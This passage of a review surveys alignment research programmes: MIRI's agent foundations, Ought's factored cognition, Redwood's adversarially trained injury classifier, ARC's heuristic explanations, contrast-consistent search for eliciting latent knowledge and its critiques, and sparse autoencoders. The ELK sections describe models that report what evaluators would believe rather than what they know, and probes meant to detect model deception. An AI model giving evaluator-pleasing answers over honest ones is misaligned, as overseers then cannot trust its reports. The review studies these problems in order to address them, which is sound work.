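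Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that solving such problems would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system. MIRI's aim was what it called deconfusion, which meant being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. MIRI hoped to gain enough understanding to pass on to AI developers before they built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

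Its clearest result was logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. The theory covers statements that a computer could settle by calculation but has not had time to, such as whether the millionth digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not help here, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start.

Logical induction treats degrees of belief as market prices. Each day the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for a growing list of statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit the market.

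Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.30. If a tenth of them are true, a trader that sells one share in each receives 0.30 and pays out 0.10 on average, for a profit of 0.20 per share. After a thousand statements it has made about 200, and it can continue indefinitely. A logical inductor's prices for digits it has not yet computed must therefore settle near 0.10.

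Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition, though it is far too slow to use. Soares thought the theory gave a clue to why people use words like "probably" about mathematics, which might matter for AI systems that reason in the same way. The theory succeeded as mathematics but was still far from making AI systems safer.

### The undisclosed programme

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work alongside the first. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein wanted a new basis for optimisation to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce error. They expected any AGI built on something like the methods of the time to be too opaque to align. Their alternative was meant to be transparent from the start, although Soares warned that it would not be able to classify images any time soon. The staff wrote much of their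 code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The older work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but MIRI thought it could now make good use of strong but otherwise ordinary engineers.

MIRI kept the technical details of its new research private. It had already checked whether logical induction was dangerous before releasing it. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research "to die soon".

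In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had described in 2018 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, some moved to other experiments and some tried to rescue the work. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year on all its work.

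Whether it is worth trying again depends on which of the three explanations is right. A better team could fix bad execution, but not a wrong theory. Because MIRI did not disclose the theory or the experiments, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

The statement covered only the programme begun in 2017, though many readers took it as a verdict on agent foundations as a whole. MIRI was still supporting its older line of mathematical research and singled out two recent pieces of it, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses.

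### The turn to policy

In 2023, MIRI changed its priorities to work mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than they expected. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than the institute and thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance human minds.

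Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to MIRI's update. She thought MIRI had the greater advantage in research over the medium to long term, and wanted it to do more technical work to support regulation, such as work on safety standards.

In the same update, MIRI promised to expand the research team. By that summer it had closed the agent foundations team instead. Abram Demski reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), when he had been out of a job for a little over a month. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee, speaking personally, still counted that team as a success. MIRI's published reasons concerned how much time was left and what else the institute could do with it. As with Turner's change of mind about impact measures, none of them was a new finding about the mathematics.

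### Ngo's defence of agent theory

Ngo accuses alignment researchers of having sped up AI, but he exempts MIRI's mathematics. He now works on agent foundations himself, though he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field. In 2026 he argued that MIRI had the kind of plan that "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agency before anyone put large amounts of money and computing power into systems they did not understand, and the world was not much worse off when that step did not succeed.

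He also considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently looks for deep scientific ideas, and so the only one that is reliably good to promote. On this view, Open Philanthropy made a serious mistake in 2017 when it gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million.

Wei Dai objected that MIRI had planned to do far more than mathematics. It intended to have a small team, potentially with just one philosopher, build a self-improving AI, and he argued that more money in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. He had criticised this plan in 2013 in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, arguing that such a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to the many philosophical problems involved. In a later post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he again favoured pausing or slowing AI.

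Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's public statements from around 2013 and said he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also relied on what Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him about its efforts to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had scaled down its aim to an AI that would carry out a limited task. This is reasonable evidence of intent, though part of it is one person's recollection, reported second-hand. Ngo seems to have accepted much of it, since his next post, *What just happened?*, cites Dai's comment in saying that MIRI was trying to build AGI itself.

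If Dai is right, MIRI did little harm partly because its first step never succeeded. Ngo replies that if it had succeeded, people who really understood agency would also have made better decisions about what to build, though nobody can check this. Ngo now argues for using the theory to align neural networks that other people will build anyway, which avoids the problem.

Other critics doubted that the theory was useful. One had found the main result behind a well-known MIRI paper on cooperation, in which two programs that can read each other's code each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. He called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and saw little connection with the AI systems now in development. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the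 same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin, and that a subject looks messy until someone finds the theory, though he allowed that some subjects stay messy. His answer is a good reason not to rule the theory out, but one could say the same for almost any programme that has not yet produced a theory.

Another objection was that a powerful theory of agency would also help people build more capable AI. Expected utility theory, which Ngo offered as a model of conceptual progress, arguably helped give reinforcement learning its idea of reward. Ngo said he had intuitions about why agent foundations would help alignment more than capabilities, but acknowledged "a deep gap" that he still had to bridge.

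### Ought and factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit, set out to test factored cognition, the assumption that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into small pieces. Debate and iterated amplification both rely on this assumption. In his talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), Andreas Stuhlmüller said the aim was to supervise an AI system's reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. The system would learn to imitate people's reasoning, including their reasoning about how to reason.

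Ought's experiments used human participants, who at first broke a task into pieces and tried to complete them. During 2019, Ought switched to having participants judge an expert's work in pieces. More than 60 people took part, for a combined total of over 150 hours a week. Judges could read only 650 characters. Ought also tried to get language models to break down questions automatically, and reached 30% accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a set of general factual questions that take several steps to answer from web pages.

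Ought (2020) reported a test on arguments about film reviews. Each argument was a small tree, with a main claim and supporting claims below it. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was plausible. For example, if the main claim is that a critic disliked a film, and one supporting step is that she called the ending "brave", someone who sees only that step can notice that it gives the claim little support.

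When participants saw only the main claim, they could not tell true claims from false ones better than chance. With one or two levels of supporting argument, the combined judgements were more accurate than chance across a range of settings. Ought described this analysis as exploratory and warned that its methods had limitations.

The result gives some support to factored cognition, but chance was an easy baseline to beat. The trees also had only two levels of claims about a film review, so they did not test the long obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

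Ought then moved to forecasting tools and later to Elicit, an AI assistant for searching and summarising research. It presented Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition because it was designed for supervising the process of reasoning, not just the outcome. Ought argued that this would be better for alignment in the long run, so it did not consider the programme abandoned.

Outsiders were less sure what Ought's work implied for factored cognition. The only comment under Owain Evans's LessWrong post announcing the 2020 results asks what happened to the work and what that implies for the approach. One alignment researcher had pointed out earlier that Ought picked tasks for which success would have supported a safety argument, such as getting people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Failure at such a task would be weak evidence against factored cognition,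 since a large number of AI assistants might succeed where people with a few minutes each had failed.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit to which MIRI often sent engineers, chose a task where it could count failures. It tried to stop a language model that continued passages of fan fiction from ever producing a continuation in which someone got hurt. A second model, the classifier, would check each continuation and reject any that described an injury. The task stood in for preventing an advanced system from taking a catastrophic action even once.

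In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had contractors write injurious passages that a classifier would wrongly accept, sometimes with a tool that suggested which words to change. They then trained the classifier on these passages and repeated the process.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious continuations of ordinary prompts, without and with the first classifier | 2.4% | 0.003% |
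| Time for a contractor to find a failure without the tool, before and after training on attacks | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time with the tool, before and after training on attacks | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The filter could be strict without making the stories noticeably worse. But most of the gain on ordinary prompts came from the first classifier, before any training on attacks. This adversarial training made the contractors' job about twice as hard, though they could still finish it in under an hour.

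Redwood's researchers later added a note to their first announcement, saying its tone was too positive for such weak results. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which they published in September 2022, reported that they had fallen well short of a classifier that never failed. Training on attacks had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and the classifier still missed some very obvious injuries. They declined to call the project a proper negative result, because poor training choices could have caused the shortfall. Redwood moved on to interpretability, and then to AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

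### ARC's heuristic explanations

ARC, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, first became known for its work on eliciting latent knowledge, then looked for a mathematical way to explain what a neural network does. Because a full proof about a large network is infeasible, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed heuristic arguments, which produce a best guess that further arguments can change. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that two quantities are independent unless someone points out a connection.

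Prime numbers give a simple example. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about 1 time in 191. But when n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, and allowing for this changes the estimate to 1 in 95. A similar correction for divisibility by 3 makes it 1 in 127. The formula that mathematicians believe but have not proved gives about 1 in 145.

ARC wanted to explain why a trained network behaves as it does. If researchers could explain why a model behaved well in training, they could flag a normal-looking answer that it later produced for a different reason. They might also be able to estimate the chance of a disastrous output too rare to appear in tests.

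In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, described problems with the agenda in a series of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One is that a model's success depends on facts outside it. Its weights may show that it has learned to continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris", but not why that is correct. Another is finding the explanations efficiently, since a method that needs far more compute than training the model would be of little use to a developer.

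ARC continued its work, and in November 2025 Eric Neyman wrote that it was making faster progress than at any time since he first worked there in 2022. He attributed this mostly to a narrower goal, which was to estimate a network's average output more accurately than one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. This goal is much easier to test than the original one because anyone can compare the errors of the two methods. In early 2026, ARC released a collection of very small networks as a challenge. It could not yet fully explain one with 432 parameters, trained to find the second-largest number in a list of ten.

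### How much the four accounts explain

Redwood's account is the most useful to someone planning a similar project because it gives the target, the measurements and reasons to interpret them cautiously. Matolcsi's account is just as specific about theory, and a researcher could work on the obstacles he describes one at a time. Soares was equally candid, but he named three possible causes without enough detail for others to decide between them. Ought released its data, including the participants' explanations, but said much less about why it changed direction.

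This difference comes partly from the programmes' aims. Redwood could count injurious text completions, while MIRI was trying to become less confused and had no numerical target. But none of the four programmes produced a reliable negative result. Redwood said its training might have been at fault, and Soares could not rule out that MIRI had carried out its research badly.

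## Contrast-consistent search, 2022 to 2026

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, regardless of how training has shaped its internals.

ELK is hard when the system knows things that its trainers don't. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and reward it for right answers on code they have checked. A model that reports whether the code works will get full marks, but so will a model that reports whether an engineer would think it works. The two disagree only about code with flaws too subtle for the engineers to notice, and nobody can label that code. ARC calls a model that predicts the engineer's verdict a "human simulator".

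A method that uses no labels cannot learn people's mistakes from labels, so it looked like a way around the problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). ARC had framed ELK as a theoretical problem about the worst case, but Burns and colleagues treated it as an empirical problem that they could make progress on with existing models.

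### The procedure

CCS relies on the fact that when a yes-or-no question has a clear answer, exactly one of "yes" and "no" is correct. It searches a model's activations for a direction that classifies one answer as true and the other as false, on the assumption that few features other than truth fit this pattern.

1. Write each question out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Burns and colleagues call this a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻.
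2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations for the last fragment of text.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activations from every "yes" version and the average "no" activations from every "no" version. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability p that the statement is true. Choose its coefficients to minimise the loss below.
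5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and say "yes" if the result is above one half.

The loss over n pairs is

L = (1/n) × Σ { [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min( p(x⁺), p(x⁻) )² }

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one probability in each pair towards zero.

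In a hypothetical example, a model has only two activations. The first depends on a statement's last word and the second on whether the statement is true. The probe gives the first activation a coefficient of 0 and the second a coefficient of 1.

| Statement | Activations | After normalisation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.88 |
| Are cats mammals? No | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | 0.12 |
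| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (4, −2) | (0, −2) | 0.12 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.88 |

The probabilities in each pair add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. The confidence term is 0.12², so the loss is 0.014, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. Normalisation has removed the first activation. Before that step, a probe could have had a low loss just by checking whether the last word was "yes".

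Flipping the probe's sign would leave the loss unchanged but reverse every answer, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used labels for this one choice, scoring each probe both ways and keeping the higher accuracy. They also sketched a way to choose without labels.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigned the higher probability, after an adjustment that made it choose each answer equally often. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

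| Model | Asking directly | CCS | Principal component analysis on the pairs | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS gained four points on average, though more than half of that came from T5. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. Probes trained on one task often worked on others. Those trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, which suggests they detected something more general than sentiment.

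The test most relevant to ELK was one in which a model's answers and its knowledge might differ. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, expecting the model to imitate the errors. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the other models were not misled, so this result rests on one model. UnifiedQA also behaved in much the same way when the added questions had correct answers, so the extra text may have been unfamiliar to the model, rather than causing it to give answers it "knew" to be wrong. Burns and colleagues noted this, and also that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying.

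After the paper came out, a curator of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, wrote that people had often named CCS as one of the biggest recent advances and that dozens had wanted to start work in this direction.

### Roger and Emmons on what the paper had shown

In March 2023 Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, published a commentary on what the CCS paper had and had not found. The paper's accuracy figures showed that CCS could find a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, and many readers took this to be the direction in which the model stores truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reports that Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, so a good score did not identify a unique direction.

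Roger also found that the loss is asymmetric. If a probe gives every input the same probability, the loss is lowest at 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the confidence term favors probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Later researchers used a symmetrical version.

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that almost all of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs. Other researchers had repeatedly told him that CCS worked by searching for logical consistency, and hardly anyone had mentioned the pairs. His evidence was a comparison Burns and colleagues had made with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the two halves of each pair, PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. PCA achieved only about three quarters of CCS's improvement over asking the model directly, but Emmons suspected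 that this was because only CCS could adjust its threshold between "yes" and "no".

Emmons credited Nora Belrose with showing why the two methods agree. For a given direction, let a be the score of a normalised "yes" version and b the score of the matching "no" version. PCA chooses the direction that maximises the average of

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when a and b have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore selects for roughly the same properties as CCS, without a special loss.

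### The DeepMind theorems

A team at Google DeepMind had hoped to detect deception by using CCS to compare what a model internally represented as true with what it said. The team liked that CCS needed no labels, since people can easily confuse what they know with what the model knows. After trying to make CCS work, the team became its most thorough critic and thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help align a system.

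Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about the loss. The first is that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, h, there is a probe with zero loss, the lowest possible. This probe is defined by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, and its loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero.

Suppose the feature is whether the question contains a digit, and we add "Is 2 + 2 = 4?" to the two questions in the table above. A probe could answer "yes" to both sums and "no" to the question about cats, getting only one of the three right. Its loss would still be zero, the same as for a probe that gets all three right.

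The second theorem applies to probes that are not perfectly certain. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, we can build a new probe by replacing p with 1 − p for both halves of each pair where the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has exactly the same symmetrical loss as the original.

The theorems show that the loss alone cannot distinguish truth from other features, but they don't show that a linear probe can represent every arbitrary feature, or that training would find it. Whether training still usually reaches truth first is an empirical question, and the theorems removed the logical argument for expecting it to.

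### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features unrelated to the right answer. The main experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell whether each review was positive or negative. The team added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest.

CCS, PCA and a simple clustering method all identified the sentiment well on the ordinary prompts. With the added words, all three fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. PCA and clustering separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts instead. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starts, but in a substantial number of them it separated the two perfectly.

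In a more natural experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion, which the team had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probes might only have detected whether the word for Alice's view matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than finding her beliefs in the model.

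In a third experiment, Alice had a general habit instead of a stated opinion. She classified short texts by topic but, because she was anti-capitalist, always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for companies, while PCA and clustering still mostly predicted the correct answers.

The effects were weaker in other settings. A single statement of Alice's view had little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, so the team had to repeat it several times to get a clear result. On a topic dataset with Chinchilla, PCA and clustering still recovered the right answers despite the bananas. Farquhar and colleagues also reported every random start, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the one with the lowest loss out of ten. The share of bad starts is therefore a poor estimate of how often the original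 procedure would fail, although keeping the lowest-loss start doesn't guarantee finding truth, since both features can have a low loss.

In one experiment without an added distracting feature, an instruction to interpret each question literally made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If CCS simply read out knowledge stored in the model, this instruction should not have mattered. This sensitivity is a practical problem because a user without labels cannot tell which prompt works best.

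### The argument over the banana result

When the team presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a commenter questioned whether the banana result was possible, since both halves of a contrast pair end in the same added word. A probe that detects "banana" would give both halves a probability of 1, which is as inconsistent as a pair can be, so CCS should have avoided it.

A member of the team replied that the probe had learned a combination of two features. The probe gives a high probability to a "positive" version ending in "Banana" and a "negative" version ending in "Shed", and a low probability to the other two, so the probabilities in each pair add up to 1. Averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) then gives the answer "positive" for every banana prompt and "negative" for every shed prompt.

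The commenter was still puzzled because normalisation is supposed to remove information about which label the prompt contains. The reply was that it removes the direction for the label but not a separate direction for the combination. The commenter said it would be shocking if language models generally represented such combinations as separate directions, and that he had looked at many similar datasets and never noticed it. If models did this for all features, a probe trained to tell "true" from "false" on banana prompts could fail badly on shed prompts.

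The team member did not claim that it always held. He thought this combination might be useful to models, and he had seen it in plots that were not in the paper, though he could not remember whether they came from the banana experiment. The explanation is therefore less certain than the result. The combined probe meets the consistency condition, which fully answers the objection about the loss.

The reply also showed why the problem would be hard to fix. On film reviews, the statement "the sentiment is positive" is true if the label matches the review. Truth is therefore a combination of a feature, the review's sentiment, with the label, and so is the banana probe. A stronger normalisation that removed all such combinations would also remove truth.

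Burns had earlier suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could examine each and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed. They argued that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. The argument is plausible, but the team had trouble demonstrating it. When they built a dataset around mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, the probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy, and did not track those beliefs. Another commenter thought that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to imitate human text, has no knowledge separate from that of the people it imitates, which would make the search hopeless.

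### A reformulation without random starts

After the critique, Laurito and colleagues (2024) clustered activations and normalised each cluster separately to reduce the effect of distracting features, which improved the accuracy of CCS in several settings. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined why the loss works by removing one term at a time and training probes on Meta's open model Llama-2-7b.

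| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which gave the method its name and logical appeal, did little without the confidence term. A probe can satisfy the consistency term in a direction along which the activations don't vary, since every probability there is close to one half. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which fits the DeepMind team's conclusion that CCS finds whatever is most prominent.

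Schouten and Bloem proposed measuring consistency relative to the amount of variation. One version of their method looks for the direction that makes the sum of the products ab as negative as possible. This keeps only the last term of Belrose's formula and drops the squares, which favour prominent features. Finding the direction is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so the result does not depend on a random start. The calculation also produces a list of directions ranked by eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the two halves of the pairs contrast along each direction.

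On nine datasets, the new method was about as accurate as CCS where CCS was reliable. Where CCS was unreliable, the new method's accuracy usually fell between that of CCS's best and worst runs. On one inference dataset, for example, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random start, while the new method scored 82%.

The ranked list is useful for diagnosis. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the method's first direction was only 53% accurate. Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples that scored highest and lowest on the first direction. They found that this direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For a question about what followed when a host served dinner, "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" fell at opposite ends. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the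 best run of CCS.

This is an improvement for studying how models represent things, but to use it for ELK, someone must still decide which direction represents truth. Schouten and Bloem could do this because people know the answers to COPA's questions.

### Tests on harder data in 2026

Roger returned to the subject with Canavan, Shrivastava and others in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested CCS and PCA alongside methods that use no probes, such as prompting a model with examples it had labelled itself. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

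Canavan and colleagues first tested the methods on data with a prominent feature other than truth. When the prompt for a maths problem indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political claims, the task was to identify which statements were factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual accuracy.

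The second challenge was imbalanced training data, since someone looking for rare malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. Easy-to-hard training reached 0.87 on the larger model, although its training data included none of these commands. No other method exceeded 0.75. On maths, however, CCS and PCA did as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

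The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method should assign high confidence on the maths and low confidence on the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but all of them assigned nearly as much confidence on the politics as on the maths.

Combining several probes, or adding some easy labelled questions, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test data were artificial, and they did not test methods that fine-tune the model. Their results still extend the 2023 criticism, because prompting methods with no CCS loss failed in similar ways. Such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

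### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues returned to ARC's original problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They represent the world as a diagram of variables and their causes, including the system's answers and the reward it gets for them. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most likely. An evaluation simulator, which is a more general version of ARC's human simulator, instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most likely.

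Their main theorem concerns training in which the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor one system over another when both do equally well on the training data, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. In the code example, perfect labels on simple programs cannot distinguish a model that finds subtle flaws from one that predicts what the engineers would miss. A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. In that case, every sufficiently capable system is an evaluation simulator.

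The proofs also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that questions refer to these variables unambiguously. Both assumptions make the problem easier than the real one, so relaxing them would not help the developers. The indifference assumption matters more, since real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well, for instance those that are simpler to represent. Nobody knows whether this favours honesty. The theorem shows only that a dishonest system *may* result, so the title overstates the finding.

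The theorem covers only training based on a system's behaviour, not methods that read activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as one possible source of better feedback. CCS tried to use interpretability this way, but its loss does not distinguish truth from other consistent features in a model's activations. This is another form of the difficulty that ARC's engineers faced, since they could not tell from a model's answers whether it was honest.

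## Sparse autoencoders scaled up, 2022 to 2024

CCS looks for one direction in a model's activations, and its users then have to work out whether that direction represents truth or something else. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead wanted to list as many directions as they could, so that people could look up what each one represents.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

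A neuron is a unit of a network that computes a single activation. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many do not, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

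According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts, usually called features, than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so the features must overlap and interfere a little. This does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input, because overlapping features, such as ones for Korean grammar and suspension bridges, are then rarely present together.

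In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks that stored features in superposition, but thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that polysemantic neurons also appear when features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, so these neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem.

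Anthropic's researchers first tried to train models without superposition. They succeeded, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a network that has one on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The team then chose to decompose the activations of ordinary models after training.

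### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE is a separate network that learns from the activations of a finished model.

1. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, from one place in the model. For each entry i in its dictionary it computes f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i), where the weights w_i and the offset b_i are learned.
2. The numbers f_i form the sparse code. The code usually has many more numbers than x, but most of them are zero for any given input.
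3. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i. Here d_i is the direction that belongs to entry i, and b is a learned constant.
4. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes |d_i|, the length of each direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the code small and the directions long.

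The SAE is trained without a predefined list of concepts. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a label for it.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

In an invented example, a model has two neurons and represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart.

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
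| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron has the same value for taxes and tennis. An SAE for this example could have one entry for each direction, the same directions as encoder weights, and no offsets. For a text about taxes, the encoder would compute −0.5, 1 and −0.5 and replace the negative numbers with zero. The code would be (0, 1, 0), and the decoder would rebuild the activations exactly.

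A dictionary with entries along the neurons' axes could also rebuild them, but it would need two active entries for taxes, with codes totalling 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 instead of 1. The sparsity term therefore favours the three concept directions. It also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage, in which the SAE learns to understate how strongly a concept is present. If λ is 0.1, for example, lowering the code for taxes from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

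The method depends on concepts rarely occurring together. If a text is about both cats and taxes, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the SAE finds each concept at half strength. If all three concepts are present, the directions cancel and the activations are zero.

### From one layer to GPT-4

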